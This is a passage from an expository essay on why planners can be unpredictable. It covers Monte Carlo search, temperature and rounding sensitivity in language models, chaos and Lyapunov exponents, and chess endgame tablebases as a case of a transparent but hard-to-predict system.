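Chance can also help a program compare its options before it acts. Chess programs have usually not used it. They consider possible moves individually, evaluate the resulting boards and rank the moves, as Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* describes. In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom described a method that uses chance, which he called Monte Carlo tree search. It became important in programs for the board game Go.

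The program starts from the current position and follows the moves that have done best so far until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. From there it plays a quick game to the end. In the simplest version, it chooses the moves in this quick game at random. It then adds the result to the record of every move along the way. After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move with the strongest record.

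Each of these quick games provides very little information, but their average can be reliable. Suppose one move wins 55% of the sampled games and another wins 45%. After a single game for each, with a coin toss to break ties, the program picks the better move only 55% of the time. After 100 games for each, it picks the better move about 92% of the time. After 1,000, it picks the wrong one less than once in 100,000 decisions.

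RandomBlue picks one move at random and plays it. A program that uses Monte Carlo tree search makes thousands of random draws, compares the results and plays the move that did best. It is still a planner, because it chooses moves for their expected effect on a goal. A strong program of this kind can reliably beat an amateur.

Backgammon programs use random samples in a similar way. In an analysis called a rollout, the program plays out the same position many times with different dice. It often does this 1,296 times (36 × 36), so that it can use each combination of the first two rolls exactly once and remove some of the luck. More samples don't correct a systematic mistake, though. If the program plays a certain kind of position badly, its rollouts will undervalue that position however many it runs.

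### Temperature in language models

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how much chance enters this draw. If the model gives token i a probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature τ is

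pᵢ(τ) = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the output is deterministic in principle, although small rounding differences can change it in practice.

A model that has learned only to imitate human text, running at temperature 1, works much like RandomBlue, because it draws each token from a forecast of what a person would have written. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, built the equivalent for chess by training models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. They used only games by players below a certain rating and didn't tell the models which moves were good.

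Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that samples directly from what it has learned cannot do better than the best player in its training data. Lowering the temperature can remove this limit by making the model play the most common move. That move is often better than a typical player's choice, because weak players make different mistakes from one another. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

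Lowering the temperature improved the average move only slightly. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%, and agreement with Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where drawing a move at random risked a serious blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because their moves were less varied and a vote among them had fewer individual mistakes to cancel out.

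### Varied wording and steady results

One bad random move can lose a chess game, but when a model writes text, many different random choices can lead to the same result. Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 17 by 24. It might choose among 16 equally likely layouts for the calculation and still reach the correct answer, 408, in 99% of runs. The user's uncertainty about the layout is 4 bits of entropy, but their uncertainty about whether the answer is right is only 0.08 bits.

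Several experiments found that temperature had little effect on average scores. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Renze and Guven gave multiple-choice problems to nine models and found no significant difference in performance between temperatures 0 and 1. It also notes that they tested no models with extended reasoning and averaged over prompt styles, which could hide effects that depend on the prompt.

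*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 in four newer models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. A model could still have lost some correct answers and gained as many others, so researchers who want to measure variation have to ask the same question many times.

Some other models are more sensitive to temperature. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks. Temperature made almost no difference to two Gemma 4 models, but the success rate of a weaker model, ministral-3, fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1.

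Training a model to get correct answers can make its results less dependent on chance. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Before and after training, they generated 64 answers to each test problem at a range of temperatures. Before training, higher temperatures made the 1.5-billion-parameter model they examined most closely less reliable on easy problems and slightly better on hard ones. After training, its success rate on each problem hardly depended on temperature.

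Qin and colleagues found that the same model's chance of solving one problem depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", although the choice made no difference to the mathematics. They suspect that reinforcement learning helps by making solutions less sensitive to such trivial choices of words. The training did not enable the model to solve any test problems that it had never solved before.

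A language model can answer some questions correctly only if its output is somewhat random. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. At temperature zero, a model always gives the same answer, so its success rate on a question is either 0 or 100%. Raising the temperature only lowered the success rate on questions the model had answered correctly at zero, but on the other questions the rate rose to a peak and then fell, because output at very high temperatures approaches random text.

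A low peak can still be useful if something checks the answers. If a model solves a question with probability P on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − P)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 92%. A programmer who can test each attempt automatically can therefore expect a working program from a model that usually fails, without knowing in advance which attempt will succeed.

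## How chaotic sensitivity differs from planning

A chaotic process is hard to predict even though it involves no chance. A fixed rule determines every step, but it enlarges tiny differences so quickly that two runs that start almost identically soon have little in common. A planner's moves can also change completely after a small change in circumstances, so chaos and planning are easy to confuse.

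### How small errors grow

A simple rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops the whole-number part and repeats. Starting from 0.314159, the rule gives 0.14159, then 0.4159, then 0.159. Each step deletes the leading digit and moves the others up one place. Someone who has measured the starting number to six digits can predict the leading digit for five steps. After the sixth step, the leading digit is one they haven't measured, so they can only guess. Measuring a seventh digit would let them predict one more step.

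This rule multiplies a small gap between two starting numbers by ten at every step. In chaotic systems generally, a small gap grows on average like this:

|δ(t)| ≈ |δ(0)| e^(λt)

Here δ(0) is the gap at the start, δ(t) is the gap after time t, and e is about 2.718. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Gaps grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. For the multiply-by-ten rule, λ is ln 10, or about 2.30 per step.

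The approximation holds only while the gap is small compared with the system. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, give the exact definition:

λ = lim (t→∞) lim (|δ(0)|→0) (1/t) ln( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| )

The inner limit shrinks the starting gap toward zero, so the gap never grows to the size of the system. The outer limit averages the growth over infinite time. Mathematicians can take both limits for a system defined by equations, but experimenters can only estimate λ from a finite run.

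In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, but the system stays within a limited region and never settles into a repeating cycle. The gap between two runs that start almost identically soon becomes about as large as the region itself, after which knowing one run barely helps predict the other. Exponential growth alone doesn't make a system chaotic. If two savings accounts earn the same interest, a penny's difference between them grows exponentially, but the balances are still easy to predict.

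The time this takes is the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

In this formula, δ is the forecaster's starting error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, ln is the natural logarithm, and T is the time the error takes to grow from δ to Δ. Better measurement helps only a little, because making the starting error k times smaller adds just (ln k)/λ to T.

Up to its prediction horizon, a chaotic system is as predictable as any other deterministic system, unlike a fair lottery, which nobody can predict even one draw ahead.

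### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out the horizon for a simplified pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an article for the research group AI Impacts. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

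Suppose the ball's path would pass the centre of a disk at a distance b. It then strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If the forecaster's value for b is wrong by a small amount db, the value for the angle is wrong by

dθ = db / (R cos θ) ≥ db / R

The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, that error has become a sideways error of at least 2L dθ. One bounce therefore turns an error db₀ into

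db₁ ≥ (2L/R) db₀ = 5 db₀

After N bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ. If the error starts at the width of an atom, roughly 10⁻¹⁰ metres, twelve bounces multiply it by at least 244 million, to about 2.4 cm or more, which exceeds the radius of a disk. A ball forecast to hit the centre of a disk may therefore miss that disk altogether.

The Lyapunov exponent here is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. With the disk's radius as the largest tolerable error, the horizon formula gives:

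| Starting error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.3 bounces |
| A ten-thousandth of a millimetre | 7.6 bounces |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 bounces |

Each row is a thousandfold improvement on the one above, but extends the forecast by only 4.3 bounces. In the units used earlier for surprise, the forecaster loses log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of information about the ball's position with every bounce.

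Measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom doesn't help. Heninger notes that quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain, and the error in velocity then grows in the same way. He presents this as a limit on any intelligence, however advanced.

Heninger's calculation favors the forecaster, because it uses the minimum error growth, fivefold, when a glancing hit would enlarge errors more, and it assumes that the forecaster knows the starting velocity exactly. He says that nobody can make the ball bounce between the disks more than 12 times, meaning that nobody can aim it well enough, though it might still happen by luck.

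### What stays predictable

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can still predict long-run statistics and the region the system stays in. Under the multiply-by-ten rule, each of the ten digits leads 10% of the time in the long run for almost every starting number. A forecaster who can't name the thousandth leading digit can therefore give each digit a calibrated probability of 10%, and can be certain that the number will lie between 0 and 1.

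Chaos prevents a forecast only when the answer depends heavily on fine detail. Nobody can predict which disk Heninger's ball will strike on its twentieth bounce, but on a real, sloping table, a ball left alone will predictably end up at the bottom.

### Closing one street

If the police close one street on the visitor's drive to the airport, the friend turns left instead of right, and every turn after that may be different. Compared turn by turn, the drives with and without the closure would look like the paths of two pinballs, with a small difference near the start followed by completely different sequences.

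Both drives still end at the airport. The diverted car may get several kilometres away from the car on the original route, but the friend keeps choosing turns that bring it closer to its destination. Nothing corrects the course of Heninger's ball. Once two paths have separated, they stay separate, and the balls may leave the triangle of disks through different gaps.

The same thing happens in chess. If an amateur playing Kasparov chooses a different fifth move, every later position may be different, but Kasparov still wins.

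Finding that small changes alter all of a system's later moves doesn't show whether they also alter its outcome. A good planner changes its moves to suit the circumstances, as a driver does when a road is closed. To find out whether the outcome is chaotic, an observer has to disturb the system and compare the outcomes.

Correction has to be fast enough to keep up with growth. If each step multiplies a deviation by g, and the planner then removes a share s of it, the deviation shrinks only when

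g (1 − s) < 1

The error in a pinball's predicted path grows fivefold at each bounce, so a player would have to remove more than 80% of it every time to shrink it. No player can do that while the ball is among the disks, yet some people are far better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Catching the ball removes the accumulated error, so the player has to predict only one shot at a time. Professionals also try to keep the ball out of the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

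A planner's outcome can be sensitive to small changes too. If the friend has only two minutes to spare, a closed street will make them miss the flight, and if the only bridge to the airport is closed, no choice of route will help. In a game between two equally good players, changing one move may change who wins. The outcome withstands small disturbances only when the planner has time, alternatives or skill to spare.

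### Rounding errors inside a language model

Language models undergo tiny disturbances all the time because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, which makes the order of addition matter. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. On the chips that run most models, the order of additions depends partly on how many requests the chips are handling at once. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers inside the model when it is run twice, even at temperature zero.

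Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured how much models enlarge differences of this kind. They shifted the numbers that represent a prompt by a minute amount and checked how much this changed the model's final internal state, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets, one of general-knowledge questions and one of harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B on ten prompts from each.

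Islam and colleagues found three regimes. In the stable regime, the shift is so small that it rounds away and leaves the output identical to the last bit. In what they call the chaotic regime, the shift does not round away, and rounding errors determine how far the output moves. In the signal-dominated regime, the shift is large enough for the real difference between the inputs to outweigh the rounding errors. The same regimes appeared with coarser and finer number formats, but at different sizes of shift.

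Increasing the shift in very small steps usually changed nothing, so the median sensitivity was zero. A few steps caused sudden jumps, which pushed the mean sensitivity to between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. These means are large because each small jump is divided by a far smaller step. The internal state moved by only 0.0001 to 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens stayed the same to four decimal places, so the model would presumably have chosen the same next token.

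The jumps matter when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues shifted the numbers representing the prompt "The capital of France is" in the Llama model until the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. They then recorded which token scored higher at each point on three grids around the tie, each extending at most a hundred-millionth from the centre along either axis. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring points disagreed. A single straight boundary across a grid would have made at most about 0.5% of neighbours disagree, while a coin toss at each point would have made 50% disagree.

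Islam and colleagues had to construct this tie because one option is normally the clear favourite for the prompt. But a long answer requires thousands of choices, and some may naturally come close to a tie.

None of this is chaos in the strict sense, because the numbers pass once through a fixed series of layers, whereas the Lyapunov exponent describes a rule that repeats without end. Some of the apparent sensitivity also came from rounding and disappeared with averaging. In a single measurement along one direction, the model appeared to enlarge a shift by a factor of more than 900, although the theoretical maximum at that prompt was 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 slightly different measurements, the factor was about 600.

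Li and colleagues face the same obstacle. A model has few layers and each applies a different rule, so they define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for a limited number of layers. They nevertheless conclude that language models are chaotic systems. As part of their evidence, they set the 5% of values closest to zero in every layer to exactly zero, and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This is weak evidence of chaos because the experiment damages the model at every layer. A test for chaos would change the starting point slightly and keep the rules the same.

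### Reasoning that suddenly diverges

Text generation does apply a rule repeatedly, since the model reads each token it has written before it chooses the next. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied this process in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran the model at temperature zero, slightly shifted the numbers that represent the prompt, and compared the long answers it produced.

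In roughly 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens. During that stretch, the difference between them existed only in the model's internal state, where it sometimes shrank. Eventually the model produced a different token in one of the runs. Every later token depended on that one, and the runs quickly diverged.

The gap between the two runs grew in jumps, so exponential curves fitted it badly. Jaca and colleagues therefore report no reliable overall Lyapunov exponent, which they could have read from the curve if the gap had grown smoothly. They suggest counting the tokens before the runs first differ.

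Limiting how much text the model could use also affected whether and when the two runs separated. When it could use only the current token, they never separated, and when it could use a very short stretch of text, they separated almost at once. With a medium stretch, the runs stayed identical for the whole test because the altered prompt dropped out of the model's context before it changed any token, leaving the same input in both runs. With a long stretch, the prompt stayed in context and the runs separated after a delay.

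The study finds strong sensitivity in a system that stays within bounds, both of which are signs of chaos, but not the steady exponential growth that defines a Lyapunov exponent. There is also a technical reason not to call the system chaotic: a model that picks each token deterministically, based on a limited number of previous tokens, has a finite number of possible states and must eventually repeat itself. However, there are so many states that this repetition would rarely matter in practice.

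This experiment is fairly close to ordinary use, because the model wrote normal text one token at a time. But the model was small, chat services usually pick tokens with some randomness, and users don't adjust the numbers that represent their prompts. Jaca and colleagues did not score the final answers, so the study shows how small changes affect the model's choice of tokens but not whether they affect the quality of its answer. One prompt asked for a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel, and two very different texts could both answer it well.

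### A model that reads its own averages

The clearest evidence of chaos comes from *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026), which used a much more artificial setup. Normally the software picks one token, such as "cat", and feeds it back to the model. Jones instead fed back a blend of all the possible tokens. If the model gave "cat" a 60% probability and "dog" 40%, its next input was 60% of the numbers representing "cat" plus 40% of the numbers representing "dog".

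Jones kept the prompt fixed and gave the model only the latest blend. This turned the model he studied most closely, Qwen2.5-0.5B, into a rule that repeatedly converts one list of 896 numbers into another. The Lyapunov exponent applies directly to such a rule. He varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal state.

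To estimate λ, Jones started a second run a millionth away from the first, reset it to that distance after every step, and averaged the growth. He classed a setting as chaotic if λ was above 0.001 per step and the run showed no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps. In one region he mapped in detail, 30% of settings met this test. He then continued a random sample of 192 of them for 100,000 steps. Of these, 143 never fell into a cycle, and the other 49 eventually did. Changing the temperature alone, without any steering, produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

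In unsteered models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the largest exponents ranged from 0.30 to 0.88 per step. At those rates, according to the horizon formula, an error of one millionth grows to full size in about 16 to 46 steps. Jones points out that even someone who knew exactly how the model computes one step could not predict a long chaotic run without also knowing the starting state to a great many digits.

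Jones next tested whether ordinary rounding errors could separate two runs. He ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice from the same start, changing only how the computer grouped them for processing. In a high-precision number format, 190 of the chaotic pairs moved more than 1% apart, at about the step their exponents implied. Of the repeating pairs, 182 stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps. When he kept the grouping the same, the two runs were identical to the last bit.

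In a coarser format that is common in practice, nearly all the pairs, including the repeating ones, separated within a step or two. Coarse rounding alone can therefore separate two runs, so their separation doesn't prove that the system is chaotic.

The chaotic loops still had a recognisable range of behaviour. In one of them, the most likely tokens formed paragraphs that began with either "The question" or "The existence", in no regular order. A forecaster couldn't predict which opening the hundredth paragraph would have, but could narrow it down to these two.

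Jones also measured how much correction a chaotic loop needs. He ran two copies side by side and, after every step, replaced a share c of each copy's output with output from the other. On average, chaos multiplies the gap between the copies by e^λ at each step, and the mixing multiplies it by 1 − 2c. The gap should therefore shrink when c is greater than

c* = ½ (1 − e^(−λ))

For a loop with an exponent of 0.098, the formula gives a threshold of 4.6%. The copies stayed together once the share reached between 4.5% and 5%. For a loop with an exponent of 0.196, the threshold is 8.9%, but in most tests the copies stayed together only at 12% or more. Below that, they agreed closely for a long time and then suddenly separated. A likely reason is that some parts of the loop's path enlarge gaps much more than average, so a corrector strong enough on average can still fail there.

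Jones's experiment comes closest of the three to chaos in the strict sense, because its runs stay within bounds, don't repeat, and separate at a steady average rate. His evidence is numerical, so it doesn't prove that the chaos would last forever. He also doesn't claim that ordinary text generation is chaotic. Ordinary models take a growing text of whole tokens as input, while his loop took a fixed prompt and a single blend of tokens.

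### When the answer stays the same

Some of Jones's tests checked answers as well as steps, using Soft Thinking, a published method in which a model reasons with blended tokens and retains access to earlier ones. Jones gave two Qwen models 96 additions of two-digit numbers, running each addition once alone and once alongside three others, so that only the rounding differed. At one temperature for each model, this changed 56% of the smaller model's answers and 55% of the larger model's. The smaller model got only 23 of the 96 additions right at that temperature.

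At a higher temperature of about 2.5, the two models got 90 and 96 additions right, and no answer changed. This doesn't show that the models corrected for chaos, because the differences may have died out on their own. In Jones's long sweeps without steering, the loops were never chaotic above a temperature of about 1.9.

He then gave several models 256 school mathematics problems and again changed only the grouping:

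| Model | Answers that changed with blended tokens | Answers that changed with ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% |

In the right-hand column, Qwen2.5-7B generated ordinary text at temperature zero and solved 89% of the problems. With blended tokens, it solved at most 30%. The other three models are trained to reason at length, and their ordinary tokens were random samples.

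For those three models, nearly all the changes came from problems where at least one run reached its length limit. When both runs finished within the limits, the grouping changed 3 of 480 answers with blended tokens and none of 477 with ordinary ones. Rounding probably altered the wording in many of these runs, in which case the steps differed but the outcome stayed the same.

However, these figures may overstate how stable the answers are in general, because problems that a model finishes quickly are probably easier. When Jones raised the reasoning limit from 1,536 steps to 4,096 and tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 128 problems, 8.6% of its answers still changed with blended tokens and 17.2% with ordinary ones.

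Jones also tested whether chaos in the artificial loop was linked to mistakes in normal use. He had Qwen2.5-7B answer 4,000 multiplication problems with ordinary random sampling. Its accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts for which its loop was chaotic. But the difference almost vanished once he allowed for the difficulty of each problem, so chaos in the loop didn't help predict wrong answers beyond what difficulty already predicted.

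## Why a transparent planner can still be unpredictable

Learning how a system works makes it easier to predict when the difficulty comes from opacity, meaning that the observer can't access the system's workings or doesn't understand them. It helps much less when the observer already understands the process but can't carry out the calculation.

### What opacity means

Philosophers have discussed opacity in computer simulations, such as climate models. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A car engine is opaque in the weaker sense to a driver who has never studied mechanics. Humphreys argues that most simulations are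 essentially opaque to everyone, because they perform so many calculations so quickly that no group of people could follow them.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that whether a simulation is opaque then depends on what counts as an element. If the elements are large stages of the calculation, a scientist can know them all, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. The philosophers Durán and Formanek proposed calling a process opaque when nobody can check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart finds this clearer but too narrow. He calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

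Burrell classified opacity by its causes in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring:

1. Secrecy. A company or government hides how the system works.
2. Lack of technical training. The code may be public, but most of the people it affects can't read it.
3. A mismatch of scale between the computation and human understanding. An expert may have full access to a machine-learning system and be able to read every number in it, yet not see why those numbers lead to a particular decision.

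Disclosure cures the first kind and education the second. The third can remain after both.

### Opacity and unpredictability come apart

A system can be opaque, unpredictable, both or neither. A calendar program that follows the leap-year rule is neither. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. Anyone who knows the rule can work out in a few seconds that 2100 won't be a leap year and 2400 will.

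A secret credit-scoring formula is often both opaque and unpredictable. Suppose a lender gives applicants 3 points for each year in their current job, subtracts 5 for each missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant with six years in the job and two missed payments has 8 points, so the lender will refuse the loan. An applicant who doesn't know the formula might think approval and refusal equally likely. The opacity causes the unpredictability here, and publishing the formula would remove both.

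A neural network can be opaque but easy to predict on a familiar task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Anyone who knows American geography, and knows that such models usually get simple facts right, could have predicted this without knowing how the network works. The researchers had full access to the network, but they needed special tools to find out how it reached the answer.

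The fourth combination is a system that an observer understands but can't predict. The clearest example comes from chess.

### A chess player with a one-sentence rule

An endgame tablebase is a database of every chess position with a given small set of pieces. For each position, it records who wins with perfect play and how long the win takes. In a winning position, a program with a tablebase can follow the simple rule of playing the move that forces checkmate soonest. The program is a planner because it chooses each move for its effect on a goal, even though another program did the hard calculation in advance.

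Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built one of the first tablebases, for king and queen against king and rook. A chess journalist who knew him describes the method in ChessBase's *How God plays chess*. Thompson's program generated all 1.9 million positions and gave a 0 to those in which Black was in checkmate. It then worked backwards, giving a 1 to every position from which White could reach a 0, then a 2 to every position in which all of Black's legal moves led to a 1. It continued until there was nothing left to mark, which took half a day.

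If d(s) is the number of half-moves (turns by one player) from position s to checkmate, and s′ is any position that the next move can reach, the marks follow two equations:

White to move: d(s) = 1 + min d(s′)

Black to move: d(s) = 1 + max d(s′)

White chooses the quickest mate, and Black delays it as long as possible. White cannot force a win from a position that remains unmarked.

This chess program involves no chance, as long as a fixed rule breaks ties between equally quick mates. It isn't chaotic either, because it knows the position exactly, so there is no starting error to grow. White is also certain to win from a marked position, whatever Black does, unless the computer breaks down or Black can claim a draw under the rule that allows this after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

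Grandmasters still can't foresee the moves. In one ChessBase story, a journalist showed Kasparov and four leading analysts two positions from the middle of a win that took about 200 moves. White needed eight accurate moves to get from one position to the other, and any deviation would have allowed a draw. The journalist asked only which position came first. The players gave up after a few minutes because the positions looked equivalent. In another position, the only winning move forces mate in 254 moves but looks irrelevant.

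Even an ending with four pieces can be difficult. Strong players usually consider queen against rook an easy win, but Walter Browne, a US champion, couldn't win it within 50 moves when Thompson's tablebase defended with the rook. Karpov and Kasparov tried together, in a hurry after a tournament round, and also failed. Peter Leko, then a talented 14-year-old, failed at first, but he worked out the winning method in his head that night and played flawlessly the next morning. Leko had become better at the ending, while the tablebase was the same and no more transparent than before.

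Lichess' *Op1*, which announces a new set of tablebases, gives examples from real games. In one, the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had exactly one move that would have saved the game. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, although they could see the whole position and knew every rule.

### The longest known wins

The longest forced mate with six pieces on the board, counting the kings, takes 262 moves. With seven pieces, the longest takes 549 moves, which researchers found in 2012 using a supercomputer in Moscow. Seven-piece tablebases are now complete, so we know that no forced mate with seven pieces takes more moves than that.

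The figure of 549 is slightly inflated. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) explains that White spends the first six moves promoting a pawn to a knight before the difficult ending begins. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes tablebases, therefore prefers to count the moves to "conversion", meaning checkmate or a winning capture or promotion. By that measure, the seven-piece record is 517 moves. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* gives the same figure as 1,034 half-moves.

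Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position in which White needs 584 moves to reach conversion. A note quoted by Simon in *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?*, an online discussion, describes an ending with one pair of blocked pawns, which two independent programs had checked, although ChessBase placed the result among endings without pawns. Conversion can't come later than mate, so mate must also take at least 584 moves. Longer wins may exist, since Lichess has tables for only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions. It considers a complete set "not on the horizon".

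If a forecaster could predict each of White's moves in the 549-move win with 99% accuracy, and the errors were independent, the chance of predicting every move would be 0.99⁵⁴⁹, or about 0.4%. Predicting that White will win, however, only requires looking up the position in the table.

### Whether a tablebase is really transparent

A tablebase is arguably about as opaque as anything can be under Humphreys's definition, because nobody could know all the entries for the roughly 420 trillion legal seven-piece positions. But if the relevant element is the rule for choosing moves, a beginner knows it. Beisbart's objection to the definition applies exactly to this case.

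Nobody could check the whole table by hand, but a patient person could check any single entry against its neighbours. If the table lists White as 39 half-moves from mate, the lowest entry among the positions White can reach in one move must be 38. Beisbart mentions a similar distinction between the opacity of a whole simulation and the transparency of its single steps.

The tablebase is partly opaque by his own definition, which asks whether people can understand why an outcome arises. The program chose the only winning move in the 254-move mate because every other move leads to a position Black can draw. But a grandmaster who asks why those positions are drawn gets only more tablebase entries, not an explanation in terms of exposed kings or trapped pieces.

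The tablebase is transparent for the purpose of prediction because the observer has the complete rule and data, understands how each move follows from them, and can check any one choice. If a calculation nobody has done counted as a form of opacity, every chess position would be opaque to a beginner who knows the rules, and the term "opaque" would no longer separate missing access from missing skill. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Publishing the lender's formula lets the applicant predict the decision, but the tablebases are already public, so there is nothing more to publish.

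### Rules with no shortcut

A transparent system can also be unpredictable without being a planner. Computational irreducibility, Wolfram's idea that some programs can't be predicted without running them, applies even to systems without goals. Two very simple rules show the difference between a program whose output can be predicted with a shortcut and one with no known shortcut.

Both rules start from a row of cells in which only the middle cell is on. They compute each new row from the one above it. Write L, C and R for a cell's left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour in the row above, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The two rules, which Wolfram numbered 90 and 30, are:

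Rule 90: new cell = L XOR R

Rule 30: new cell = L XOR (C OR R)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one is.

Under rule 90, the pattern stays symmetrical, so the middle cell's two neighbours always match. The middle cell is therefore off in every row after the first, and you can predict its value in the millionth row without computing the rows in between. Under rule 30, the middle cell's first ten values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. No comparable argument gives the millionth value, and the obvious way to find it is to compute a million rows. A shortcut may still exist. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether the work of finding the nth value must grow at least in proportion to n.

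Irreducibility is different from chaos, where forecasts fail because forecasters don't know the starting point exactly. Under the multiply-by-ten rule from the previous section, a forecaster who knows that the starting number is exactly 1/7 can use its repeating digits, 142857, to work out that the leading digit after a thousand steps will be 5. With rule 30, the forecaster has no such method even though they know the starting row exactly.

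Irreducibility means that an observer has to compute every step, but an observer with a faster computer can get ahead of the process. If one machine computes a row of rule 30 every second, an observer whose laptop computes a million rows a second can soon know what the slower machine will show next week.

Rule 30 has no goal, so an observer can't predict its outcome by assuming that it will reach one. The observer can only make statistical forecasts, such as that the middle cell will be on about half the time. Finding a good chess move may also require a long calculation with no shortcut. For chess extended to boards of any size, finding perfect moves provably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. But an observer who knows that a perfect player wants to win from a winning position can predict the win without predicting the moves.

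Humphreys describes something similar to irreducibility in agent-based simulations, which give many simulated individuals simple rules and let them interact. Large-scale patterns often appear that researchers would not have found without running the simulation. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that if a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it wouldn't be obvious how to recognise turbulence or temperature in the huge amount of data it produced. An observer can know every step and still not know how to describe the result. If a planner's goal is known, the observer can use that goal to describe the result.

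### What looking inside a planner adds

Inspecting a planner can tell an observer several things, which improve different forecasts:

| What the observer learns | Effect on outcome prediction | Effect on step prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's goal | Shows which result to expect | Rules out moves that plainly defeat the goal |
| How it selects actions | Shows how reliable it is and where it may fail | Small, unless the observer can do the calculation |
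| A plan it has already formed | Shows what it intends this time | Gives the planned steps, if the plan doesn't change |
| The full program and inputs, with a computer to run them | Gives the result | Gives every step |

Predicting the outcome depends partly on knowing the planner's goal, and inspection may be the only way to learn that goal before the planner acts. If a grandmaster were letting a child win, someone who could read the grandmaster's thoughts would correctly predict that the grandmaster would lose. Knowing the planner's selection rule helps in judging its competence. An engineer who sees that a chess program never looks more than three moves ahead can predict that deeper combinations will defeat it, without predicting any of its moves.

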